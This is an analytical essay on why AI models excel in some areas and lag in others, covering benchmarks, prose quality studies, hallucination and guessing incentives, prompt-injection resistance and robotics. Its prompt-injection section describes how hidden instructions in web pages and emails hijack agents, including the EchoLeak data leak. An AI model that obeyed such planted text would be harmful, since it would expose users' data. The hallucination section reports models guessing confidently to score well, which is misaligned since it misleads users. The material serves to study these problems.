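Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark questions. Occupations with larger total wages were more likely to be covered. The benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could plausibly help with, but very little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is about as exposed to AI. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little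 or no coverage. That estimate is probably too high, because the set of benchmarks is incomplete and leaves out tests that models have already mastered.

If purchased data were the main cause of progress, models should be much better at a lawyer's tasks than at a court clerk's equally difficult tasks. This is hard to check because high wages attract both training data and benchmarks to a profession. The closest substitute is the workers' ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected. These gave no sign that models were better at computing jobs than at others in 2025, though labs have surely spent the most on computing.

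Suppliers could provide better evidence. They often sell the same environments to several labs and know which labs bought them and when. If a supplier compared how much buyers and non-buyers improved on an independent test of the same profession, it could estimate the effect of its product. The estimate would be too high, because labs that buy accounting tasks probably work harder on accounting in other ways too. Even a small difference would be informative, though.

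### Why teach skills one at a time?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has questioned this approach. In the 2025 interview with Sholto Douglas, he asked whether labs would need to build a special environment for every skill, which might take a decade. That December, he argued that new employees learn the programs a company uses from instructions, mistakes and colleagues, without needing a purpose-built course for each one. If models will soon be able to learn on the job like this, he reasoned, labs are wasting money by teaching them Excel in advance. Otherwise, AI that can do most jobs must be further away than the labs claim.

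The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second, because a lab can profit from a model that is good at Excel this year even if next year's model could have taught itself. Patel also pointed out to Douglas that a lab can spread the cost of training over every copy of a model. If a lab spends $20 million on accounting tasks and a million accountants use the result, the cost is $20 per accountant, far less than it costs to train one person.

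Douglas answered that labs are trading people's time against computing power. If the final reward is good enough, a model can eventually learn a skill by trial and error. Paying experts to break the skill into steps, or to reward partial success, lets the model learn it in fewer attempts. On this account, environments save computing power, and how many a lab needs depends on how much the model already knows.

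Another reply is that environments teach habits that are useful in many jobs, such as reading all the files before starting and checking the result before handing it in. The GDPval prompt shows that one such habit can improve work across many occupations, although the habit came from an instruction, not from training. Labs seem to want this kind of transfer, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in an environment should build on common skills. But a founder told them that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, don't carry over as well to other abilities. General habits also would not have been enough for Anna's agent to raise the August 2027 deadline. Doing that required knowing the tax rule and realizing that she would want to hear about it.

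Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he considers a preview of AI research because programs can check many results in both fields. He also cites a METR assessment that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the previous year's rate, probably mostly because of its own use of AI.

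In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that current models are poor learners. Patel argues that this makes them less productive, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics still can't replace Patel's video editor. But Patel now expects AI researchers, who will increasingly be AI systems themselves, to find better ways for models to learn, so nobody will have to build an environment for every job.

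One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that this skips the hard part, which is turning vague goals into tasks and scores that a model can't game. Labs pay suppliers largely for that work. Patel replied that the most important improvements in data come from AI researchers with no expertise in other fields. As evidence, Patel described a study of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, run with the Princeton student Jerry Han. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text.

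The study supports Patel's reply for pretraining, where a lab needs enormous amounts of reasonably good text. It doesn't settle the question for professional work, because most of what labs buy from experts goes into post-training, where a few thousand well-made tasks can make a difference. An AI researcher who knows no tax law can filter out bad web pages, but would have trouble writing the criterion that Anna's agent failed.

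Mercor is planning on lasting demand for this expertise. According to 茄子, the company expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030, with most of the rest coming from businesses that want models trained and tested for their own work. If Patel is right about 2030, those businesses may be able to explain the job to a model by then as they would to a new employee.

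## Has reasoning-focused training helped or harmed prose?

Writing is one of the most common uses of chatbots, but no program can check whether a paragraph is good. If verifiability determines where models excel, prose should lag behind mathematics and code. If developers' choices determine it, prose should lag whenever labs focus on something else. People who complain about AI writing often conflate three claims: that prose has improved more slowly than mathematics and code, that it got worse in some releases, and that training models to reason was the cause. There is decent evidence for the first claim, but much less for the other two.

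### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.2

At a town hall for developers on January 26, 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman said OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing by prioritizing coding and reasoning. He described this as a temporary trade-off over resources and said future versions of GPT-5 should write better than the older GPT-4.5.

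Altman's statement is good evidence that developers' priorities affect prose, because developers rarely name a skill they have neglected. But he was talking about where OpenAI had put its effort. The third claim requires that training a model to reason makes it write worse, and he didn't say that. Neglect also doesn't fully explain a decline, since a neglected skill might be expected to stay the same. Prose may get worse because every release involves new training, and a lab that isn't measuring prose won't notice the damage.

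OpenAI had earlier shown more interest in prose. Altman called an unreleased model "really good" at creative writing and had it write a story about AI and grief, which divided readers, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*.

Five weeks after the town hall, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) described the new model as a "stronger writing partner". The announcement supports its accuracy claims with figures, such as 26.8% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes questions when the model can search the web, but it illustrates the improvement in writing with two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work. In the older model's poem, his hands tremble "from the tenderness of leaving". In the newer one, he has spent forty years carrying "births, apologies, court summons". Most readers would probably prefer the newer poem, but one pair of poems chosen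 by OpenAI can't show that the model writes better in general.

Later entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe fixes to irritating habits. A March update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and one in May made answers shorter and less reliant on bullet points. None of the entries compares the new models' prose with GPT-4.5's, which was due to leave ChatGPT in June.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its tables of results covered code, mathematics, science, office work and computer security. They included a test of transcribing string quartet scores, but no test of prose. In the announcement, OpenAI promotes the kind of writing businesses pay for, such as well-structured documents and succinct slides.

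### Blind comparisons of stories

The most direct test of whether reasoning training affects fiction is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026). Models wrote short stories from 20 premises, mostly from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, read 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from an older or more conventional model. The readers chose between the two without knowing which was which.

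| Reasoning model | Compared with | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% |
| GPT-5, automatic effort | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% |
| GPT-5, high effort | GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the study can't show that either kind of model wrote better stories. The DeepSeek comparison comes closest to isolating reasoning training because R1 and V3 share a base model, though their later training also differed in other ways. Any gain in the stories was far smaller than the gains DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought in contest mathematics. Readers chose R1's stories as more emotionally stirring 61% of the time, but as more engaging only 39% of the time.

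The GPT comparison is less controlled, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in much besides reasoning, but it is still a useful test of the claim that prose got worse. Many users complained that GPT-5 read "colder" than GPT-4o, but these readers chose GPT-5 for empathy about 69% of the time. Readers in a blind test may therefore not share a widespread impression of decline. The result doesn't rule out a decline in GPT-5.2, a later model whose users complained about its writing in general, not just its stories.

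More reasoning at the time of writing made little difference in the study. Letting GPT-5 reason for about one and a half times as long raised its share of votes by 2.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. However, OpenAI reported that its reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 for help with writing, among other things. Both use the same underlying model, but o3-pro reasons for longer.

*R2-Write* (2026) compares reasoning models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with their non-reasoning counterparts on two writing benchmarks. Reasoning improved writing scores, but by much less than it improved mathematics scores. This fits the claim that prose has improved more slowly, although scores on writing benchmarks and mathematics exams aren't directly comparable.

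### Which stage of training narrows a model's writing

A model can write well and still write nearly the same story every time, so researchers measure variety as well as quality. They usually convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far apart the lists are.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of Olmo 3's outputs changed through training. Olmo 3 is an open model with 7 billion weights, and its developers released copies from every stage of three training routes that start from the same base model. One route uses only reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The other two, which produce a reasoning model and an ordinary assistant, use imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues had each copy write 16 answers per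 prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, and used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to compare the stories with the base model's.

| Route | Variety kept, all tasks | Variety kept, stories | Wins against the base model's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 93% | about 100% | about 50% |
| Reasoning model | 38% | about 37% | over 97% |
| Ordinary assistant | 34% | about 37% | over 97% |

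Reinforcement learning alone left the stories about as varied and as good as before. This is evidence against the idea that practice at checkable tasks damages prose, and also against the idea that it greatly improves it.

The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety across all tasks during imitation, when it copied about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. The reinforcement learning that followed restored 4 points. Reasoning-focused training can therefore narrow what a model writes through the examples it copies. The ordinary assistant ended up just as narrow, losing 38% in imitation and another 23 points in preference training, but its imitation stage started from the reasoning model's, so the two routes aren't fully independent. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning model from thinking before it answered, its stories became slightly more varied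 and slightly worse.

Beating a raw base model is easy, so the 97% is weak evidence that the stories are good, but it does show that narrowing and improvement can happen together. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found something similar with human judges in a small poetry contest. The base versions of Meta's Llama always produced the most original poems, but post-training made the poems more pleasant, and the judges mostly preferred the pleasant ones. Readers may be happy with that trade-off in a single poem, but they will notice the sameness if they read fifty.

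### A preference for familiar text

Preference training such as RLHF could cause some of this sameness without any help from reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor familiar text because it is easier to take in, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They describe the score that an answer receives as

reward = true quality + *α* log *p* + noise,

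where *p* is the probability the base model gives the answer, which stands in for how typical it is, and *α* is the weight people put on typicality. RLHF also penalizes the model for drifting away from the base model, with a strength *β*. The policy that does best under both pressures writes each answer with a probability proportional to

*p*^*γ* × *e*^(true quality / *β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

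If people prefer typical text at all, *γ* is greater than 1 and training exaggerates the base model's habits. Suppose three openings for a story are equally good, and the base model writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Training raises the most common opening's share to 66% if *γ* is 2, and to 92% if *γ* is 5. In mathematics, quality outweighs familiarity because a problem has one right answer, but in fiction many answers are about equally good, so familiarity decides which one people prefer.

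To test this, Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful, with *α* estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Some of that preference may be justified, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

The timing of the loss in variety is a bigger problem for the theory. On a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety, poems from one Llama-based model scored 45.4% before post-training, 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before preference training. Typicality bias probably makes models more predictable, but it can't be the main cause of the loss unless it also influences which examples people choose for imitation, which this experiment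 didn't test.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves a man named Liam in an empty home. With the new prompt, it wrote one story about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ collapsing mid-song.

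People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Ask for one at a time | Ask for several | Ask for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for several. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities as well was no better than just asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. The request for probabilities may not matter much, but both results show that training hides a good deal of variety without destroying it.

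### Why different models write alike

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies also give similar answers. They asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, such as writing a motto or a product description. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

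In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of answers, a large one calling time a river and a smaller one calling it a weaver. They don't settle why models converge, but suggest shared training data or training on one another's output. Olmo's reasoning route shows how training on other models' output could happen, since Olmo learned from millions of answers by two other models.

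In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. About 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, so the habit persists. But the other answers included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and trains, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

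They also object to the 0.8 threshold because answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which makes them look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers collected by Jiang and colleagues exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also use the river metaphor fairly often.

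This sameness makes AI prose seem worse than it does in tests of single passages. It also arises from imitation and preference training, which labs used before they had reasoning models.

### Training aimed at prose

Several groups have tried to train models specifically for writing. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) proposes a way to do this without a reward signal or expensive examples of reasoning from a stronger model. The method starts with a good finished text, works backward to reasoning that could have led to it, and trains the model on that reasoning.

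*Writing-Zero* (2025) instead tries to build the verifier that writing lacks. It first trains a judge model that states its own principles and writes a critique before choosing between two texts, then uses the judge's choices as the reward for training a writing model.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses three reward models, for length, writing quality and formatting, to train a model to write very long texts. The trained model significantly outperformed leading reasoning models and models trained by imitation, both on two writing benchmarks and in human evaluations. Reasoning before writing improved its planning and coherence. So reasoning can help with prose when models are rewarded for their prose. However, length and formatting are the easiest parts of writing to check, and better control of them could account for some of the gain.

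The strongest evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compares AI prose with that of trained writers. Twenty-eight writers from leading creative writing programs in the United States wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages from each author.

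The team then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had imitated. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabeled pairs of human and AI excerpts. No writer judged their own work.

| Readers | Question | Chose AI, prompted only | Chose AI, trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | about 27% | 58% |
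| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | about 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | about 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. An odds ratio of 8.16, for example, corresponds to readers choosing the AI excerpt 74% of the time. (The figures in the "prompted only" column are conversions on the same basis.)

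Training on an author's books turned the expert readers' clear preference for human writing into a modest preference for AI writing. Training a model and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81 per author, and results weren't better for authors with more text. The training also removed the usual signs of AI prose. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from the trained models. Before this training, the experts liked excerpts less the more detectable they were, and clichés explained about a sixth of that effect, compared with almost none afterward.

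The result is narrow. Each specially trained model contributed a single excerpt, so this part of the experiment rests on 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. The instructions described what should happen in the passage, so the model didn't have to invent a plot. Imitating Han Kang for 450 words is also easier than developing an original voice of similar quality. Still, a small amount of well-chosen text was enough to produce this result in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and had no verifier for this task.

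### Who decides what is good

Before the special training, general readers slightly preferred the AI excerpts to the human ones for quality, while trained writers rejected the AI excerpts about three times out of four. Trained writers also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 when judging the quality of these excerpts, while general readers scored 0.08. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. This near tie doesn't show that readers found the passages equally good, because it could also result from disagreement about which were better.

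The seven students who compared reasoning models agreed barely more than chance (an agreement score of 0.07). One chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another only 37%. Checks on how carefully they had worked suggested that they disagreed because of taste rather than carelessness.

Disagreement like this makes progress hard to see. Suppose readers choose by quality one time in five and otherwise by personal taste, which favors each model equally often. A model whose stories were always better would win only 60% of votes, the share GPT-5 won against GPT-4o. A small lead in such a study could come from a small improvement or from a large one that most readers don't care about.

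Model judges give consistent answers, but those answers can differ sharply from people's. The same study built a judge from several language models and calibrated it on human ratings of earlier stories, and its scores correlated fairly well with those ratings (0.64). The judge then rated the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs, though by an average of only 0.4 points on a five-point scale. People gave those stories 55% of their votes. A lab that relied on this judge would have concluded that reasoning training had greatly improved its models' fiction.

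Other studies find that model judges do worst on questions of taste. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, no model judge agreed satisfactorily with people about how attractive or moving a text was. The judges also agreed with people less about the overall creativity of AI-written texts (average correlation 0.20) than of human-written ones (0.34). Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that model judges matched the average less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. The difficulty with similar answers is a serious weakness in a training reward, because a model that is already fluent mostly produces answers of similar quality.

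Human studies avoid this bias, but they are slow. The story-writing comparison from November 2026 used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it can't show whether GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 writes better fiction.

### Why prose lagged

Lack of attention is the best-supported explanation. Altman gave it as the reason for GPT-5.2's poor writing, and the experiment with authors' books shows that a little attention can improve prose a lot. If the lack of a verifier had held back short passages of prose, $81 of training without one shouldn't have changed the experts' verdict. The evidence that reasoning training itself damages prose is weak. Such training has probably done most of its harm by taking staff and computing power from other work.

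But the authors' books also gave each model a definition of good writing and plenty of examples. A general assistant has no such definition, because it has to write for millions of people with different tastes. A developer who trains it on their combined preferences is likely to get prose that few people object to and few admire. Readers' disagreement also weakens a lab's incentive to improve prose, because even a large improvement may hardly show in the votes.

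Short passages of prose are hard to check mostly because readers disagree about them. But trained writers agree with one another well enough to provide a usable standard, so a lab could train for a particular readership if it accepted that others might like the result less. Novels are harder because a judge has to read the whole book, and a lab can't train a model on judgments of many thousands of novels if each one takes a reader several days.

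## Weaknesses that lasted despite heavy effort

OpenAI admitted neglecting prose, so weak prose fits the view that developers' priorities determine where models excel. Weaknesses that developers have tried hard to fix are a tougher test, because they should mostly be gone if that view is right.

### What counts as a fair test

A lasting weakness is good evidence against the view only if it meets four conditions:

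- Developers have documented their efforts to fix it. Otherwise, neglect could explain it, as it may for counting coffee mugs.
- It costs them money, so they have a reason to keep trying.
- They have worked on it for several years. Object recognition looked hard for decades, then improved sharply once researchers used the right hardware.
- Somebody has measured it recently, because many results from 2025 are already out of date.

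### Why models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call *hallucination*. This problem has existed as long as chatbots have, and it makes them risky to use in fields like law and medicine. Developers do work on it. For example, OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on hallucinations.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

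They trace the problem first to pretraining. A model can learn spelling because words follow patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then imagine testing this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and prove that

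model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday, there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the classifier misjudges 10% of statements and the model is well calibrated, at least 19% of the model's responses will be false.

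A related result estimates a base model's minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, which indicates how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by other researchers that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never state a falsehood if it said "I don't know" to everything else. It is harder to explain why developers haven't trained models to say this more often.

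Their answer is that tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Human judges in RLHF can also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

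Kalai and colleagues propose stating the cost of a mistake in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that is 60% sure of each of 100 answers would expect 60 points under ordinary scoring. With the penalty it would expect to lose 60, so it should decline to answer.

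The remedy requires the model to estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that larger models do this fairly accurately on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't get right, which also include those it answers partially or not at all.

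The rates vary widely between models. In October, they were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall. Opus's published scores imply that it got about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Argon got 48 right and 2 wrong. Which did better depends on how much harm a mistake does.

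| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a mistake costs nothing | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

(The one-point column gives the published scores. The others are calculations from rounded figures.)

The best model depends on how much mistakes matter. Opus scores highest on an ordinary test, which doesn't penalize them. Carbon scores highest when a mistake loses one or three points, and Argon scores highest when a mistake loses nine. With a nine-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident.

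### What less guessing costs

Results from an earlier version of the test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), suggest how much Argon's caution reduced its accuracy. Argon got 50% of the questions right, 5 percentage points below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Per 100 questions, Astra gave about 24 more answers than Argon, with 13 more right and 11 more wrong. If the two models knew much the same facts, Astra's extra answers were right only slightly more than half the time. Those answers would raise its score under ordinary scoring, but would lower it by about 21 points if three points were deducted for each mistake.

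On the current test, Carbon gave about 13 more answers per 100 questions than Argon, and about 10 of those were right. Most of that gain probably came from greater factual knowledge, since guessing would have added many more errors.

### Does the spread reflect priorities?

Google's progress suggests that a developer can greatly reduce guessing within a year. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test launched in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Argon's rate was lower still.

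OpenAI's priorities are harder to infer. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, has a section on factuality. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has sections on professional work, computer use, code style and security, but none on factuality. The hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These changes are consistent with OpenAI focusing less on factuality, but the headings of an announcement are weak evidence of what a company worked on.

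On its internal hallucination test, OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found launch-day revisions that lowered both models' rates, but the drop is large in either version. OpenAI may therefore have worked hard to reduce some kinds of false statements while leaving its models prone to guess at obscure facts.

Test scoring no longer fully explains the guessing either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of its main index to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would add nearly 3 points to its index score, more than half of its 5-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The net gain would still be almost 2 points if the model also got ten fewer answers right per 100 questions. OpenAI had a competitive reason to reduce guessing,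 but it may have worried that a more cautious model would also decline questions on other tests or annoy customers.

An easy check would be to rerun the test after telling GPT-6.2 Astra that each mistake loses three points. If it guessed much less, it could already identify which answers were doubtful, and its usual guessing would mostly reflect training priorities. If it kept guessing, it probably couldn't identify them.

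Current evidence suggests that developers can largely choose whether a model guesses, but that gaps in its knowledge are harder to fix. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test when Artificial Analysis compiled its rankings, but still failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

An AI agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may come across text written to take control of it, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. Developers have known about this problem since about 2022, and it limits what customers can safely let agents do. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose a company's data without any action by the user.

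Models have become fairly resistant to attack. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own testing, and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) reports Google's claim that the success rate of indirect attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon fell to 0%.

A 97% success rate would be excellent for a coding agent, but it is weaker as a defense against attacks because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.87% chance of working and attempts are independent, 24 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 100 give a 95% chance. Even if a company ran 1,000 attacks and none worked, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%.

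The bigger difference from an ordinary benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems, is that the opponent adapts. Attackers study a new defense and look for whatever it misses, so a score on last month's attacks can overstate protection against next month's. For example, PromptArmor, an AI security company, says that the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* test still sometimes succeed against Carbon, and that it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks do. The company has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result and Google's can both be true because they come from different attacks.

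Some testers try to keep up by collecting new attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes the attacks for its safety tests from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

Models' vulnerability to hidden instructions is evidence against the view that verifiers decide where models excel. A program can often check whether an agent leaked a file or ran a forbidden command, so developers can train against known attacks at scale. Developers also care about the problem, but they can't collect attacks that nobody has invented yet.

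Agents also have to follow some of the instructions they read. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual, or to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be safe from this attack but much less useful. Developers can limit the damage, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends data to anyone new, but each approval makes the agent less convenient.

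### Driving and housework

Driverless cars show that heavy effort can overcome a very difficult problem, but slowly. Google began its project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several US cities. General Motors put more than $10 billion into a rival, Cruise, but stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

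Part of the difficulty is that safety takes a long time to verify. In the United States, road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. A company's cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that they were at least that safe. Developers can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but neither is a perfect guide to fatal crashes. This slow feedback may help explain why METR found that Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly than AI models did at software and mathematics.

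Household robots are at an earlier stage. The best recent measurements come from Artificial Analysis, which tests how well general language models control robot arms in its laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic tasks, and Artificial Analysis is adding harder ones. These scores are weak evidence of whether a robot could do housework, because the laboratory has none of the clutter, pets or children of a real home.

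Driving is easier to automate than housework in several ways. Roads have markings and shared rules, and a company can choose which city to start in. A driving system mostly controls steering and speed, while a humanoid robot has dozens of joints to control. A car mainly has to avoid touching things, but a household robot has to handle wet glasses and tangled laundry without breaking or dropping them. Carmakers can also record millions of miles of human driving, whereas ordinary housework leaves no record of how hard people grip each plate.

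Household robots aren't yet a fair test, because large commercial investment in humanoid robots is recent, even though researchers have worked on household robots for decades. Tesla, for instance, announced its humanoid robot in 2021. If household robots improve as slowly as driverless cars did, useful ones could still be many years away, and that wouldn't show that the effort had failed. But AI has progressed so fast in other fields that driverless cars may be a poor guide.

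### Learning on the job

Patel complains that models learn poorly from experience, which may be another lasting weakness. A model's weights normally stay fixed once a customer starts using it, so whatever it learns about the customer's business has to go into notes or other stored text.

Developers are working on this. OpenAI's coding tool now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Previously, the tool repeatedly summarized the session, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed.

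Models can learn a lot within a single task, as Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a simulation that tests whether models can apply what they learn to new situations. In it, a model controls a humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. The model practices each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

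Even this test covers only a few practice runs, while an employee learns over months. A better measure would compare the number of mistakes an agent makes in its first week at a company and in its fiftieth, using the same underlying model. Without such results, it is too early to count learning on the job as a weakness that has lasted despite heavy effort.

### Weaknesses that developers overcame

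Weaknesses that have shrunk are just as relevant as those that lasted, because anyone who looks only for lasting weaknesses will find some, even if developers fix most of the problems they work on.

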